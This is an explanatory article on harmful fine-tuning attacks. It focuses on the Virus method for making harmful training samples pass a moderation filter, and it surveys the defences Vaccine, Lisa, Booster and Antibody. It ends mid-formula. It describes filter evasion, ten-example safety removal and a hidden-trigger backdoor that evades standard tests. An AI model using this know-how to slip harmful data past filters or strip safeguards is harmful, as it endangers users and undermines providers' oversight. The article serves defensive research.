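# Virus: harmful fine-tuning data that passes moderation filters, and the defences against it

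## Fine-tuning services and the risk of harmful training data

Virus is a method for testing the filters that AI companies use to screen customers' fine-tuning data. Tiansheng Huang and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published it in January 2025. They used it to show that training data can pass a filter and still make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

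A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it unpleasant. This process does not teach it to refuse requests, so developers add safety alignment, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests while staying useful for other requests. In the simplest version, they collect harmful questions, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to produce the refusal.

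Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. Each sample pairs a prompt $x_i$ with a wanted answer $y_i$. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which amounts to making the supplied answers more probable. Every sample enters the sum on the same terms. If some of them pair a harmful question with a helpful answer, training makes that kind of answer more probable too, and it does so by changing the same weights that produce the refusals. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that weakens a model's safety alignment, whether or not the customer intends it.

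### From upload to hosted model

In fine-tuning-as-a-service, a provider trains its model on data a customer uploads, then hosts the result for that customer. According to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon each offered customers some way to fine-tune models or had announced plans to.

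A tutoring company that wants a model to solve school maths problems in its house style might gather 500 worked problems, format them as questions and answers, and upload the file to a fine-tuning service. The provider screens the file, trains the model on its own machines, and lets the company's software send questions to the new model through an interface. The company has no access to the weights and little control over the training. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's service for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, customers could change only one training setting, the number of passes over the data.

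The Virus study divides this path into three stages:

1. **Safety training.** The provider aligns the model before any customer data arrives, and controls both the data and the method.
2. **Filtering.** The provider applies guardrail moderation: a classifier screens the uploaded samples and removes those it judges harmful. The provider chooses the classifier, but the customer chooses what the classifier has to judge.
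3. **Fine-tuning.** The provider trains the aligned model on whatever the filter has left, then hosts it.

(Much of the literature describes only two stages, alignment and fine-tuning, because it leaves the filter out.)

In this threat model, the customer controls only the training data. The customer uploads $n$ samples, of which a share $p$, the harmful ratio, is harmful and the rest is ordinary task data. With $n = 500$ and $p = 0.1$, the default in the Virus experiments, the upload contains 50 harmful samples and 450 maths problems. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by the same Georgia Tech group, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also assume that the provider may keep its own harmful questions and answers for building defences. This set must not contain the attacker's samples, because knowing them in advance would make the defence trivial.

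Customers upload such data mostly by accident, according to the survey, because they collect text from their own operations and do not, or cannot, clean it first. Huang and colleagues also describe a deliberate case, in which a customer poisons the model to frame the provider. The harmful answers then come from the provider's own servers, which makes liability hard to deny. A more obvious motive is that the customer wants a model that will help with something harmful. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) have this kind of misuse in mind in *Antibody*, a more recent defence paper from Monash University.

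### Leakage ratio, harmful score and fine-tune accuracy

The leakage ratio is the share of harmful samples that the filter lets through. If 20 of the tutoring company's 50 harmful samples survive, the leakage ratio is 40%, and the provider trains on 470 samples of which about 4% are harmful. (That assumes the filter throws out no maths problems by mistake. The leakage ratio does not count such mistakes.)

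The harmful score is the percentage of harmful test questions that the model answers harmfully, so a lower score is safer. Researchers put harmful questions to the fine-tuned model, and a second model trained to recognise harmful text classifies the answers. The Virus study used 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a public collection, and Nguyen and colleagues used 699 from a related test set.

Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's own task after fine-tuning. For the tutoring company, this is the share of new maths problems the model gets right.

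A provider needs all three because each is easy to achieve at the expense of another. A filter that rejected every upload would have a leakage ratio of zero but prevent customers from fine-tuning at all, and a model that refused every request would have a perfect harmful score but solve no maths problems. Huang and colleagues therefore require a defence to keep the model safe after enough training on the customer's data, while letting it do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence.

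Accuracy also gives almost no warning that safety has gone. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 samples built around GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and raised the harmful ratio step by step with no defence in place:

| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 2.05 | 10.68 | 15.59 | 19.06 | 23.94 | 27.85 |
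| Fine-tune accuracy (%) | 12.23 | 11.83 | 11.43 | 10.90 | 10.90 | 10.53 |

The model was already poor at maths and got slightly worse, while its harmful score rose more than thirteenfold. A customer who checked only the maths would probably notice nothing. The size of the upload also matters. The same researchers found that, with the ratio fixed at 20%, larger datasets improved accuracy but made the model less safe, as one would expect when it is trained on more samples of both kinds.

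The leakage ratio measures the share of harmful samples that get past the filter, but not their effect on the model. A sample might pass because it has lost whatever made it dangerous, so only the harmful score can show whether the samples that got through did any damage.

One weakness of the harmful score is that it depends on what the judge counts. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares three defended models after fine-tuning on poisoned data. A moderation tool rated one model's output the least harmful, yet that model refused only 20% of harmful prompts. Another refused 50% but produced slightly more harmful text. These numbers are noisy, and the first model refused 40% in a repeat run. All three had refused every harmful prompt before the poisoned fine-tuning, so a safety test on the day of release would have found no difference between them. The models therefore have to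 be measured after fine-tuning.

### Ten examples for under twenty cents

In October 2023, an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford made harmful fine-tuning a practical worry for providers. They used two models whose developers had put great effort into safety, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the public fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful question-and-answer pairs, going over the data five times. Then they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst grade. It is similar to the harmful score, but the two are not interchangeable.

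Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took only five updates to the weights, and to 80.0% with a hundred.

None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had not simply memorised ten bad answers. Stanford HAI's brief, written by members of the same team, interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning adds no new behaviour and only removes the guardrails on what the model could already do. This interpretation fits the numbers well and would explain why so little data was enough. However, the results don't show that ten harmful samples ruin any model, because in these runs the ten samples were the whole dataset, whereas in the threat model above they are hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones.

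An obvious remedy is to screen the data before training on it, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service already did this at the time, but it flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues, who reported their results to OpenAI before publication, also tried other tools on the same examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21% of the harmful answers, and two other widely used classifiers flagged 17% and 27%. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 examples the worst grade. One could fairly conclude that filtering had failed only because the filters were poor, and that a stronger classifier would catch this kind of data.

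Filtering also has the practical advantage of leaving the training procedure unchanged. The main alternative is to repeat safety training after every customer's job. Huang and colleagues object that this would be computationally expensive, because alignment datasets are large, and might undo some of the customer's fine-tuning.

But the 2023 study also found two problems that a better classifier would not obviously fix. The researchers wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. None of the tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular and benign instruction dataset, also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8%.

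The second of these seems to depend a lot on the set-up, since fine-tuning on clean maths data left a harmful score of only about 2% in the table above. The first is harder to dismiss, and Qi and colleagues inferred from it that attackers would adapt to whatever filter a provider installed. They also pointed out that screening requires inspecting customers' data, which raises privacy and intellectual-property problems. Fifteen months later, the Virus study tested the prediction about adaptation against a purpose-built moderation model, which let through up to 100% of the harmful samples.

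### Before, during and after fine-tuning

A filter works on the data. A provider can also work on the model, and researchers sort those defences by when they act.

An alignment-stage defence is a change to safety training, made before any customer data arrives, that makes alignment harder to undo. The provider makes this change once, however many customers follow. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that such a defence is fixed in advance and may not hold when a customer's job involves many or large training steps.

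During fine-tuning, the provider can alter how the model learns from the upload, for instance by mixing in safety examples, though this adds work to every job. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

After fine-tuning, the provider can test the model and refuse to release it, or try to repair it. But tests can miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues produced a model that gave harmful responses mainly when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on their standard test, which would make it seem nearly safe, but 63.3% when the trigger was present.

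Filtering does not fit neatly into this scheme because it takes place after safety training but before any weights change. Nguyen and colleagues list data-filtering methods among the fine-tuning-stage defences. Whichever stage filtering belongs to, evidence suggests that one layer of defence may not be enough. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences from different phases against each other under common conditions, and found that a defence confined to one phase rarely works against attacks from another.

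### The Georgia Tech group's work, 2024 to 2025

Huang's group had built defences at all three points before it attacked the filter.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), posted in February 2024, changed safety training so that harmful data would shift the model's internal representations less. Lisa followed in May and acts during fine-tuning. According to *SLDR* (2026), a later defence paper, it alternates between safety data and the customer's data while limiting how far the weights can drift. In August the same group posted *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), which removes harmful weights after fine-tuning. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), first posted in September 2024, returned to safety training, this time to make the model learn more slowly from harmful samples. The survey followed later that month, setting out the threat model and sorting the field's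 defences by stage. *Vaccine* and Lisa appeared at NeurIPS 2024, *Antidote* at ICML 2025 and *Booster* at ICLR 2025, all leading machine-learning conferences.

Virus came last in the series, in January 2025, and is the only attack. The group had by then spent a year on defences inside the model, so it had some interest in finding that filters outside the model fall short, although that does not make the measurements wrong.

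Virus does not seem to have been published in a journal or at a conference. dblp's publication record for Tiansheng Huang, last updated on 28 December 2025, lists both Virus and the survey only as preprints, and Nguyen and colleagues still cited Virus as a preprint in 2026.

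## What the Virus experiments show about moderation filters

Qi and colleagues (2023) tried off-the-shelf classifiers, which missed most of the openly harmful answers, so their results didn't show how much a purpose-built filter would help. In *Virus*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first measured how much such a filter helps, then asked whether a customer could get past it and still do damage.

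The Virus researchers simulated the whole path from safety training to finished model on their own machines. They started with the raw version of Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model with eight billion weights, which lacks Meta's safety training. They aligned it on harmful questions paired with refusals. The filter was Llama Guard 2, a Meta language model of about the same size that labels text as safe or unsafe. The harmful fine-tuning samples came from BeaverTails, and the ordinary ones came from one of three tasks: GSM8K (solving maths problems), SST2 (deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative) or AG News (sorting news articles into four topics). The researchers trained the model for 20 passes over the samples that got through the filter. They then gave it the 1,000 BeaverTails test questions and used the BeaverTails project's own classifier to evaluate the answers.

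"Virus data" below means harmful samples that the researchers altered so that they would pass the filter and keep their effect on the model.

### The default case

The default upload, as before, mixes 50 harmful samples with 450 maths problems.

| Upload | Leakage ratio | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | no harmful samples | 4.1 |
| 50 unaltered harmful samples, no filter | 100% | 55.8 |
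| 50 unaltered harmful samples, filter on | 38% | 17.6 |
| 50 Virus samples, filter on | 100% | 31.3 |

Llama Guard 2 passed 19 of the 50 unaltered harmful samples (38%). It passed every sample when the upload held only maths problems, so an honest customer would have lost no data. Filtering lowered the harmful score by 38.2 points, to 17.6. This is a large benefit, and Huang and colleagues themselves call moderation an effective mitigation. But 17.6 is still more than four times the score after training on maths alone, and the 19 samples responsible for the difference got through without the customer altering them to evade the filter.

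With Virus data, all 50 samples passed the filter and the score rose to 31.3. Virus therefore restored 13.7 of the 38.2 points that the filter had removed, a little over a third. The model trained on 50 harmful samples both here and in the unfiltered run, so the altered samples must have been weaker on average than the originals. The filter still had an effect despite the 100% leakage ratio, because the customer ended up 24.5 points short of what unfiltered data would have achieved.

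In an earlier attempt by the same researchers, the altered samples also passed the filter every time. But training on them produced a harmful score of only 14.1, lower than training on crude data that the filter had mostly removed.

### More harmful samples, larger uploads and other tasks

Huang and colleagues then varied the harmful ratio while keeping the upload at 500 samples and the filter on. The scores in the next two tables are harmful scores in per cent.

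| Harmful ratio | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful data | 3.2 | 9.3 | 17.6 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Virus data | 5.4 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 33.8 | 48.0 |

At a ratio of 0.01, the upload contained five harmful samples, and neither Virus data nor unaltered data did much damage. The score of 3.2 is below the 4.1 for maths alone, but the choice of 1,000 test questions can by itself move a score of that size by about a point either way. From 0.05 upwards, Virus data did clearly more damage than unaltered data, and at 0.10 it did more than twice as much.

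The headline increase in harmful score of "up-to 21.8%" comes from the last column, where the score is 48.0 with Virus and 26.2 with unaltered harmful data that went through the same filter. The difference is 21.8 percentage points, or a relative increase of 83%. This is the largest such gap in any of the tests, and the average over the five ratios is 11.5 points.

Next they held the ratio at 0.10 and changed the size of the upload.

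| Samples uploaded | 100 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Unaltered harmful data | 3.1 | 5.6 | 17.6 | 24.7 | 31.8 |
| Virus data | 6.6 | 12.9 | 31.3 | 39.7 | 42.6 |

In the middle row, a customer who uploads 1,000 samples with crude harmful data gets a score of 31.8, the same as Virus achieves with 500. A filter that misses a steady share of harmful samples protects less as uploads grow, because more harmful samples get through. Real fine-tuning jobs can be much larger than this, and customers have a reason to upload more, since accuracy on the maths problems with Virus data rose from 21.9% for the smallest upload to 34.9% for the largest.

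Harmful scores were lower on the other two tasks but followed the same order. On SST2 the score was 2.2 with ordinary data, 13.4 with unaltered harmful data and 23.0 with Virus data. On AG News the scores were 1.3, 13.9 and 21.2. Virus data reduced fine-tune accuracy only slightly, from 93.7% to 93.4% on SST2, from 79.3% to 75.4% on AG News and from 32.0% to 30.4% on the maths task. Oddly, unaltered harmful data cut accuracy on AG News to 54.0%, which a customer or provider might well have noticed.

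### Is it "reckless" to rely on a filter?

Huang and colleagues conclude that relying on moderation is "reckless" because it "cannot solve the inherent safety issue of the pre-trained LLMs". This seems right as advice against using a filter as the only defence. It would be right even without Virus, since crude data alone produced scores of 17.6 and 31.8 with the filter running. Virus shows that a capable adversary can do considerably more damage. The claim about an inherent safety issue goes further than the experiments, which tested one filter on one model and don't show what a better filter would have caught.

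The biggest limitation of the experiments is that the researchers altered the samples using the internal weights of both the filter and the model under attack. Their own threat model assumes that the customer controls only the uploaded data, and commercial providers normally keep their weights secret. A service that uses a public filter to screen data for a public model is exposed roughly as the experiments suggest. For a service whose model and filter are both private, the experiments are a warning, but they don't show how large the danger is. An attacker with access to the weights could easily afford the attack, since the computing for 50 samples cost about $34.

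The experiments also used only one of several available moderation filters. The paper lists others, including WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian, but reports no tests of them in the main text or the appendices. Meta had already released Llama Guard 3, the tested filter's successor, when the study came out. The experiments don't show whether samples prepared against one filter would get past another. No other group seems to have repeated the tests since, on this filter or any other.

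Even the 38% leakage ratio for unaltered data is not a constant. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Llama Guard over datasets of openly bad medical and financial advice. It flagged between 76% and 99% of the data, as did GPT-4o acting as a judge, so at most about a quarter would have got through. The data were different and the filter was probably a newer version, and a provider's leakage ratio clearly depends a lot on both.

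The model tested has eight billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, and its safety training consisted of imitating refusals, which is much less than a commercial developer does. The score of 31.3 therefore probably should not be applied to a hosted product. But more elaborate safety training did not protect GPT-3.5 Turbo from fine-tuning on ten harmful examples in 2023, so there is no strong reason to expect it to protect a model here. The test questions come from the same collection as the harmful training samples, which may make the damage look broader than it was. The tables give single figures without error bars. Random variation in which questions were chosen could shift a score near 31 by about three points, and repeating the training might shift it further. This variation is too small to explain a gap of 13.7 points, but it could easily account for the smaller differences.

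Finally, the simulation doesn't include a check of the model before it is hosted. A provider that asked a model with a score of 31.3 even a hundred harmful questions would probably notice that it was unsafe.

### Does ordinary data damage safety as well?

After fine-tuning on ordinary data alone, the scores were between 1.3 and 5.6. Huang and colleagues say these results contradict Qi and colleagues, who had found that benign data can seriously weaken a model's refusals. Who is right matters for filters because benign samples contain nothing to flag.

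The contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because the two groups used different data and training settings. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, which are broad collections of instructions and answers, and a set of conversations about images. They did not use GSM8K, which the Virus paper gives as an example of their benign data. One pass over Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%, and one pass over Dolly raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. The Virus tasks are far narrower. Qi and colleagues also trained for one pass and updated all of the model's weights, while the Virus experiments used 20 passes and LoRA, a technique that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspected that such settings explained the disagreement and left the question for later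 work.

(Their own numbers also hint at a little damage. In the size test, the score after maths alone rose from 2.2 to 5.6 as the upload grew from 100 problems to 1,000.)

Some later work supports them. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the harm done by fine-tuning on harmless datasets. Better settings cut unsafe responses in their tests from 16% to about 5%. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates (bigger steps when adjusting the weights) and smaller batches generally did more damage when fine-tuning on Alpaca.

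The closest thing to a direct check is *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council. They trained four models on five benign datasets and asked each one 1,840 unsafe questions. Training on GSM8K raised the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model used in the Virus experiments, from 5.1% to 6.9%, and raised its maths accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%. Safety generally got worse in the first pass or two through the data and then recovered, which they could not explain. If this pattern is common, a test after one pass would find a model near its least safe point, and a test after 20 would miss the dip. That could explain much of the dispute, although the study stopped at five passes.

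Other results suggest the opposite. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training on GSM8K or SST2, two of the three Virus tasks, made attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models succeed more often. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 100 benign samples badly disrupted refusals when training updated all the weights. Even with samples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, more than 52% of harmful requests succeeded. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training on the model's own answers did much less harm than training on benign answers people wrote to the same questions, which suggests that part of the problem is how new the text is to the model.

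Safety scores can depend on the test questions and the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K was safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. Models trained to answer in a single letter or word tended to answer harmful questions the same way, and Llama Guard 3 rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. SST2 and AG News also train models to give such short answers. The Virus experiments used a different judge, which may have treated a reply such as "positive" as harmless, so the low harmfulness scores on those two tasks could partly reflect a model that had stopped giving proper answers to any question.

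Fine-tuning on a narrow task with careful settings seems to do little damage, while fine-tuning on broad instruction data with aggressive settings can do a lot. Huang and colleagues were right that benign data is not always dangerous, but their three tasks could not show that it is usually safe.

### Harmless-looking data beyond Virus

Some training data is false but not harmful in any way that a moderation filter checks for. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on false versions of recent news events, one event at a time. The more the model still represented the true version internally after training, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and GPT-4o at most 1.2%, although nobody had disguised the data and both filters worked well on the openly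 harmful advice mentioned above. The study measured bad behaviour in general, so its results cannot be compared with a harmful score. But they do suggest that a filter can also miss damaging data from customers who are not trying to evade it, such as a company updating a model's knowledge with facts that the model continues to represent as false.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, 2025) tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service and concluded that defences which judge samples one by one are fundamentally limited in the misuse they can prevent. At Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) showed in a deliberately one-sided test that data can pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production and still misalign a small research model. The OpenAI tests partly answer the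 objection that Virus was tested only in the laboratory. Anthropic's result makes it harder to blame the weakness on Llama Guard 2 alone. However, the company describes its monitor as one of several defences, and the test involved no others.

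## How Vaccine, Lisa and Booster work, and how well they hold up

Because filters miss some harmful samples, a provider also has reason to limit the damage those samples do in training. Vaccine and Booster do this by changing safety training, and Lisa does it by changing fine-tuning. None of them identifies which samples are harmful.

Huang's group tested all three defences mainly on Llama-2-7B, with harmful samples from BeaverTails. Scores are comparable only within a paper, because the safety data and training settings changed between papers. For example, with 1,000 SST2 samples at a harmful ratio of 0.1, the undefended model (one given ordinary safety training and ordinary fine-tuning) scored 55.2 in the Vaccine paper and 33.7 in the Booster paper.

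### Vaccine

Each layer of a language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which it passes to the next layer. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues ran the safety-training data through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the embeddings had moved. The more harmful samples the customer's data contained, the further the embeddings moved. The researchers named this "harmful embedding drift" and conjectured that it breaks alignment, because the shifted embeddings may no longer carry the right information about the question. The evidence is a correlation, which fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it. In one run, the drift began to climb after about 1,000 steps and the loss on the safety data after about 1,500.

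Vaccine's remedy is to shift the embeddings on purpose during safety training, in the most damaging direction available, and train the model to refuse anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,\epsilon;\,x_i,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful question, $y_i$ is its safe answer, $N$ is the number of such pairs, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\ell$ is the training loss. The perturbations $\epsilon$, one for each layer's output, have an overall size $\|\epsilon\|$ of at most $\rho$. The inner maximisation finds the perturbations that raise the loss most, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low despite them.

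Solving the inner problem exactly would be too expensive. A first-order approximation gives the perturbation for layer $l$ as $\epsilon_l = \rho\, g_l / \|g\|$, where $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output and $g$ is the gradients for all layers together. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of safety data through the model and compute the gradients $g_l$.
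2. Scale them to get the perturbations $\epsilon_l$.
3. Run the same batch again with the perturbations in place, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient.

The direction of the perturbation matters. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, using random noise instead raised the harmful score by 7 points and lowered fine-tune accuracy by almost 20 points.

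Each step runs the model twice, so it takes about twice as long (0.73 seconds instead of 0.37 on Llama-2-7B) and uses about 0.1 GB more memory. The provider incurs this overhead once, during safety training.

Vaccine's headline result is a reduction in harmful score of up to 9.8 points, from 52.6 to 42.8, when fine-tuning on 1,000 SST2 samples at a harmful ratio of 0.05. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. At a ratio of 0.2, the harmful score fell by only 3.4 points, from 60.0 to 56.6. Scores were high even without harmful data. The undefended model scored 48.6 after fine-tuning on clean data, and the Vaccine model seems to have scored 43.8 before any fine-tuning. The experiment therefore tested whether Vaccine could stop a poorly aligned model from getting worse, but a provider would more likely want to know whether it can keep a well-aligned model safe.

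### Lisa

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Vaccine's protection wears off when a customer's fine-tuning job takes many training steps. It proposed alternating between safety data and the customer's data during the job instead.

Simply alternating between customer data and safety data helped a little. On SST2 at a harmful ratio of 0.1, the harmful score fell from 51.6 with no safety steps to 46.0 when half the steps used safety data. But a provider would rather not use half its computing for safety steps, and with 100 of them for every 900 customer steps, the score was 48.4.

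In the schedule that uses less computation, 900 steps move the weights a long way towards values that suit only the customer's data. The next 100 steps move them only part of the way back before another 900 move them away again. Huang and colleagues saw signs of this in their measurements. The gradient of the two losses combined fell at first and then rose, when it should have approached zero, and the weights were still moving considerably between switches after 20,000 steps. They called this "excess drift" and suggested that it probably caused the instability.

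Lisa limits the drift with a proximal term, a penalty on moving far from the point where the previous phase ended:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ L_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the safety data and $L_{\text{user}}$ is the loss on the customer's upload. The index $t$ counts the cycles, $\theta_t$ is the weights at the end of the last customer phase, $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$ is the weights at the end of the safety phase that follows, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the trainer takes 100 steps on safety data, saves the weights, takes 900 steps on the customer's data, saves again and repeats. At every step the penalty adds $\mu$ times the distance travelled since the last save to the gradient, so the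 pull back towards the saved weights grows with that distance. Huang and colleagues also proved, under standard assumptions, that the process converges if $\mu$ is large enough.

With 5,000 SST2 samples at a harmful ratio of 0.1, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 51.6 to 40.2 and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 95%. With or without Lisa, the model scored about 35 after fine-tuning on clean data, so Lisa prevented roughly two thirds of the increase caused by the harmful samples. On GSM8K, a maths dataset, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 but also reduced accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%.

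Some of Lisa's safety comes from the model learning less from all the fine-tuning data, harmful or not. On SST2, using the penalty without the safety data gave a lower average harmful score than the full method (32.5 compared with 39.6), but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. The safety data seems mainly to let the model change enough to learn the task.

Lisa adds about 8% to training time and 3 GB to memory use. This is much less overhead than doubling the length of safety training, but it recurs for every customer.

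### Booster

The diagnosis in *Booster* concerns the weights. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful samples quickly lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including answers it had never seen, while fine-tuning on SST2 slightly raised it. They called a single update in this direction a "harmful perturbation". Booster simulates one during safety training and penalises the model according to how much the update achieves:

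$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big(L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\Big),\qquad \theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|}$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, which the provider keeps for this purpose. $\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$ is its gradient, $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated update, $\theta'$ is the model's weights after that update, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

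Suppose the loss on harmful answers is 2.0. If the simulated update reduces it to 1.5, the drop is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 5$, the paper's default, the penalty is 2.5. If the update only reduces it to 1.9, the penalty is 0.5. If two sets of weights refuse equally well, training therefore favours the one whose harmful loss falls less. The penalty depends only on the size of the drop, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 also gives a penalty of 0.5. Huang and colleagues first tried raising the harmful loss itself, but the model tended to collapse into repeating a single word.

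Each step of Booster needs three gradients:

1. Compute the gradient of $L_{\text{safe}}$ on a batch of safety data.
2. Compute the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$ on a batch of harmful data.
3. Move the weights temporarily to $\theta'$ and compute the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$ there, on the same harmful batch.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and update it with $\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\big(\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\big)$.

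(The exact gradient would also include second derivatives, which are very expensive to compute, so the researchers approximate that part as a constant.)

Safety training with Booster took 1.86 hours, compared with 1.06 for Vaccine and 0.54 for ordinary training, and used 8.5 GB more memory than ordinary training. Booster adds no time or memory to fine-tuning.

The Booster paper compares all three defences on 1,000 SST2 samples, this time starting from a model that had been aligned. The figures are harmful scores in per cent.

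| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

Booster is clearly the best here, and its accuracy never fell below 92%, but its lead over Lisa depends on the size of the fine-tuning job. With 2,500 samples at a ratio of 0.1, Booster scored 50.9 and Lisa 51.5, against 75.3 for the undefended model (lower is better). On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster scored 36.7, barely better than the undefended model's 40.7, while Lisa scored 14.3. This is roughly what one would expect, because Lisa keeps correcting the model throughout fine-tuning, whereas Booster's protection has to survive training on the customer's data.

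Booster is also sensitive to its hyperparameters. The harmful score stayed between 5 and 9 for $\lambda$ from 5 to 20 but reached 77.2 at 100. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score from 8.3 to 72.4, more than twice the undefended score. Booster needs little harmful data, since 50 samples worked about as well as 5,000, although 20 were too few. These samples came from the same collection as the attacker's. The threat model allows this because the samples themselves were different, but a real provider could not count on so close a match.

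### How they fared in later tests

Nguyen and colleagues retested Vaccine, Lisa and Booster for *Antibody* at a harmful ratio of 0.2, and mostly averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives average harmful scores for Llama-2-7B on four tasks and for three models on GSM8K.

| Method | Four tasks, one model | One task, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.6 | 23.5 |
| Vaccine | 40.9 | 26.7 |
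| Lisa | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| Booster | 19.0 | 11.1 |
| Antibody | 7.0 | 0.9 |

Vaccine was worse than no defence on both averages. It helped slightly at low harmful ratios (7.2 compared with 10.7 at a ratio of 0.05 on GSM8K), so its failure seems to be a more severe version of the weakness reported in the Vaccine paper, where the benefit shrank as the ratio rose. Lisa and Booster held up much better, but their ranking was the reverse of the one in the Booster paper's main table. Booster's score also rose a lot when Nguyen and colleagues trained for more passes over the data or at a higher learning rate.

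Antibody itself is partly a descendant of Booster. Its safety training looks for weights around which the harmful loss is flat, and its update rule reduces to Booster's if one keeps the strength of the penalty constant. During fine-tuning it then scores each of the customer's samples by

$$r_i=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)},$$

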